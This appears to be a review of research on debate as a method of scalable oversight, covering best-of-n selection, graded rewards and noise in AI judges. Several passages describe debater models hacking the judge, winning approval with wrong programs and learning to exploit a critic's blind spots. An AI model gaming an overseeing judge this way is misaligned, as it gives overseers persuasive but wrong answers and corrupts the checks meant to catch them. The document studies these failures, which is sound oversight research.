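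In 2026, researchers at Arcadia Alignment approximated debate training by selecting the most successful arguments, without updating any model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. In some tests, it also wrote 20 replies to each critique. The main judge, a weaker model called Qwen3.6-35B, then estimated the probability that each solution was correct. The researchers simulated a better critic by favouring the critiques that lowered this probability most, and a better proposer by favouring the solutions whose probability stayed highest after those critiques.

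They used best-of-n selection, which draws n candidates at random and keeps the one with the highest score. If the method draws with replacement from a pool of N candidates, the one ranked r-th from the bottom is chosen with probability

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With a pool of 50 and n = 10, the top candidate is chosen 18 per cent of the time and one of the top ten 89 per cent of the time. The researchers could therefore calculate the effect of stronger selection without sampling new arguments.

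The method needed graded scores because a few sampled votes would have produced too many ties. Suppose each of 50 solutions has a 90 per cent chance of winning any vote. With five votes each, about 30 of them would get a perfect score, and the choice among them would be arbitrary. Coarse scores are less of a problem in training, because luck tends to average out over many updates, whereas best-of-n keeps only the top-scoring solution.

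Reading the judge's probability avoided most ties and took only one run per debate. Saving runs was important because the full procedure already needed about 52,500 debater outputs per question and cost roughly $500. But the judge had to answer without reasoning first, unlike the judges in most realistic training.

The researchers tested debate on 28 questions involving programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming questions, selecting for the judge's approval alone raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. On the puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding a critic reduced judge hacking on the programming questions and the proofs. Letting the proposer reply helped further on the programming questions and puzzles but reduced accuracy on the proofs.

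Selecting better critiques made no significant difference to the proposer's accuracy. However, stronger selection relied on fewer critiques, which made the estimates noisier, so training a critic could still have a modest benefit that went undetected.

The result is also consistent with the failure of frozen critics in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs. Best-of-n only chooses among solutions the model already writes, and it treats each question separately. In a long training run, a proposer can learn a critic's blind spots on one question and exploit them on the next. A frozen critic might therefore be good enough for best-of-n selection but not for training.

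In another test on the programming questions, the judge reasoned before answering, and the researchers estimated its score from eight sampled verdicts. The results barely changed, except that the proposer became more accurate when there was no critic. Of all these studies, this test comes closest to varying the noise in the judge's verdicts. But it added reasoning and sampling noise at the same time, so any harm from the noise could have cancelled some of the benefit of the reasoning.

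A follow-up comment on the post compared averaging the judge's scores over several critiques of the same solution with using only the most damaging critique. Averaging had a large effect. Choosing the most damaging critique added little, except on programming questions with replies. This suggests that a single critique is a noisy test of a solution, even when the judge's score for each debate is exact.

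In one published example, the judge's estimate depended heavily on the critique. A program used an incorrect formula for the average number of moves in a random walk. For a walk that starts between two endpoints and must visit both, the formula gives 6. One critique also gave 6 and found no contradiction, and the judge put the program's chance of being correct at 59 per cent. Another gave 4 and concluded that the formula was wrong, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The post presents the second critique as a successful counterexample, but the right value is 5. The critique was right that the formula was wrong, but its own calculation was also wrong, and the judge didn't catch the error.

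### Graded rewards in the first training runs

Earlier debate training also used graded scores instead of sampled verdicts. In 2023, Anthropic described runs in which versions of Claude 2 argued for different answers to questions about a passage that the judge couldn't read. The debaters didn't see each other's arguments. Each debater's reward was based on the difference between the judge's logits (the raw scores a model converts into probabilities) for the two answers.

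The debaters became more persuasive, and the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1 to 77.7 per cent over 50 training steps. But the judge was also learning from the correct answers, so the gain doesn't show that better debaters made it more accurate. The researchers found no strong relationship between the debaters' strength and the judge's accuracy.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, did find such a relationship with a judge that stayed fixed during debate training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on similar questions, with one debater arguing for the correct answer and the other for a tempting wrong one. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo they had already trained on human judgements. Debate training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31 to 67 per cent and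 the judge's accuracy by 4 points. Training a model to persuade the judge without an opponent gave no such improvement in accuracy.

The debaters' skill also transferred to a different judge. The correlation between win rates under the original judge and under GPT-4o was 0.98 for the debaters and 0.51 for the models trained without an opponent. The debaters had therefore learned fewer tricks that worked only on the original judge.

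Arnesen and colleagues also tested different forms of reward. Their training method, a version of direct preference optimisation, learns from pairs of speeches for the same side. The usual version records only which speech is better. Theirs also uses the judge's confidence after each speech, C₁ and C₂, to set a target probability of preferring the first:

1 / (1 + e^(−7(C₁ − C₂)))

The target is 52 per cent when the judge's confidence is 0.51 after one speech and 0.50 after the other, and 94 per cent when the figures are 0.9 and 0.5. The usual version treats both cases as equally clear wins.

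After one round of training with each reward, all three graded rewards produced better debaters than the binary one. The debater trained on the judge's plain confidence did best, winning 58 per cent of debates against a model trained on the log-odds of that confidence and 59 per cent against one trained on the logarithm of that confidence. The log-odds reward is close to Anthropic's, and gives slightly more for raising the judge's confidence from 90 to 99 per cent than for raising it from 50 to 90.

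This comparison tests how to turn a judgement into a reward. It doesn't test verdict noise, because the binary version used the same confidence scores and discarded the size of the difference, without adding random errors. The researchers also averaged over some of the debaters' randomness by scoring each opening speech on two continuations of the debate, but they didn't test how much this helped.

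### A training failure attributed partly to noise

Guan and Hou's results were much less encouraging. They trained Llama models with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters in a version of prover-estimator debate, again using questions about long passages. Stronger models acted as the oracle, checking each debate's final claim several times and taking a majority vote.

The estimator learned directly from the oracle's labels after every round, while the prover learned from rewards only every five rounds, so a 100-round run gave the prover about 20 updates. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, and the larger models showed no clear improvement. Training the largest model for 120 rounds took four days.

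Guan and Hou describe this as a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, although the prover changed so little that it may have failed to learn at all. They list noisy rewards among the likely causes, along with small models and poorly constructed subclaims, but they didn't vary the oracle's noise on its own. In a published example from the 3-billion-parameter model, the final claim had little to do with the one it was meant to support, so even a perfect oracle would have given the players almost no information about the original answer. Reducing noise might therefore not have been enough.

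As a next step, they propose starting with claims that a program can check and measuring how often the oracle agrees with itself before any training. They would then train the estimator separately until its probabilities became reliable. If the prover still failed to learn, noise in the oracle would be a less likely explanation.

### What nobody has varied

Researchers make several claims about noise in debate, but few of their experiments test those claims directly.

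| Claim | Source | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging eight votes smooths the reward | Kenton and colleagues | No training comparison between different numbers of votes |
| A noisy judge may slow a critic that argues for the truth | Kenton and colleagues | Slow learning, which a stubborn judge could also explain |
| Fixed answer checks should make runs less variable | Kenton and colleagues | Only one run with the answer checker |
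| Noisy rewards contributed to the training failure | Guan and Hou | No run that changed only the noise |
| Graded preferences train better debaters than binary ones | Arnesen and colleagues | A direct comparison, but without added noise |

*MADRAG* (2026) describes an essay-scoring system that puts all the sampling randomness in the debaters, running them at temperature 0.7 and the judge at zero. Its designers chose 0.7 after reading a small number of outputs, and didn't compare the whole system's accuracy at different temperatures. They also didn't train the debaters, so the work doesn't show whether putting the randomness in the debaters helps training.

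*MADA-RL* (2026) trains small models as generators and critics. Greater diversity among the agents seemed to help slightly, but the effect was not statistically significant over ten random seeds. In *Debate as Reward* (2026), a panel of several copies of one model debates whether a research idea deserves a reward, and the panel's verdict is used to train the model that proposed the idea. The experiments varied the roles on the panel but not the randomness of its verdicts. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes using several judges as another option that researchers have rarely tested.

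For a direct test, researchers could train the same debaters with 1, 8 and 64 votes per debate, with everything else unchanged. If verdict noise mainly delays learning, the runs with fewer votes should reach similar accuracy later. If it also slows judge hacking, the runs with more votes should learn faster at first but may start hacking the judge sooner. A second set of runs could keep the judge fixed and vary the debaters' temperature or entropy bonus.

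Such a test would need more repeats than most of these studies ran. If accuracy varied between random seeds with a standard deviation of one point, detecting a two-point difference 80 per cent of the time would take at least four runs at each setting. Kenton and colleagues found a peak improvement of about two points from adding a critic.
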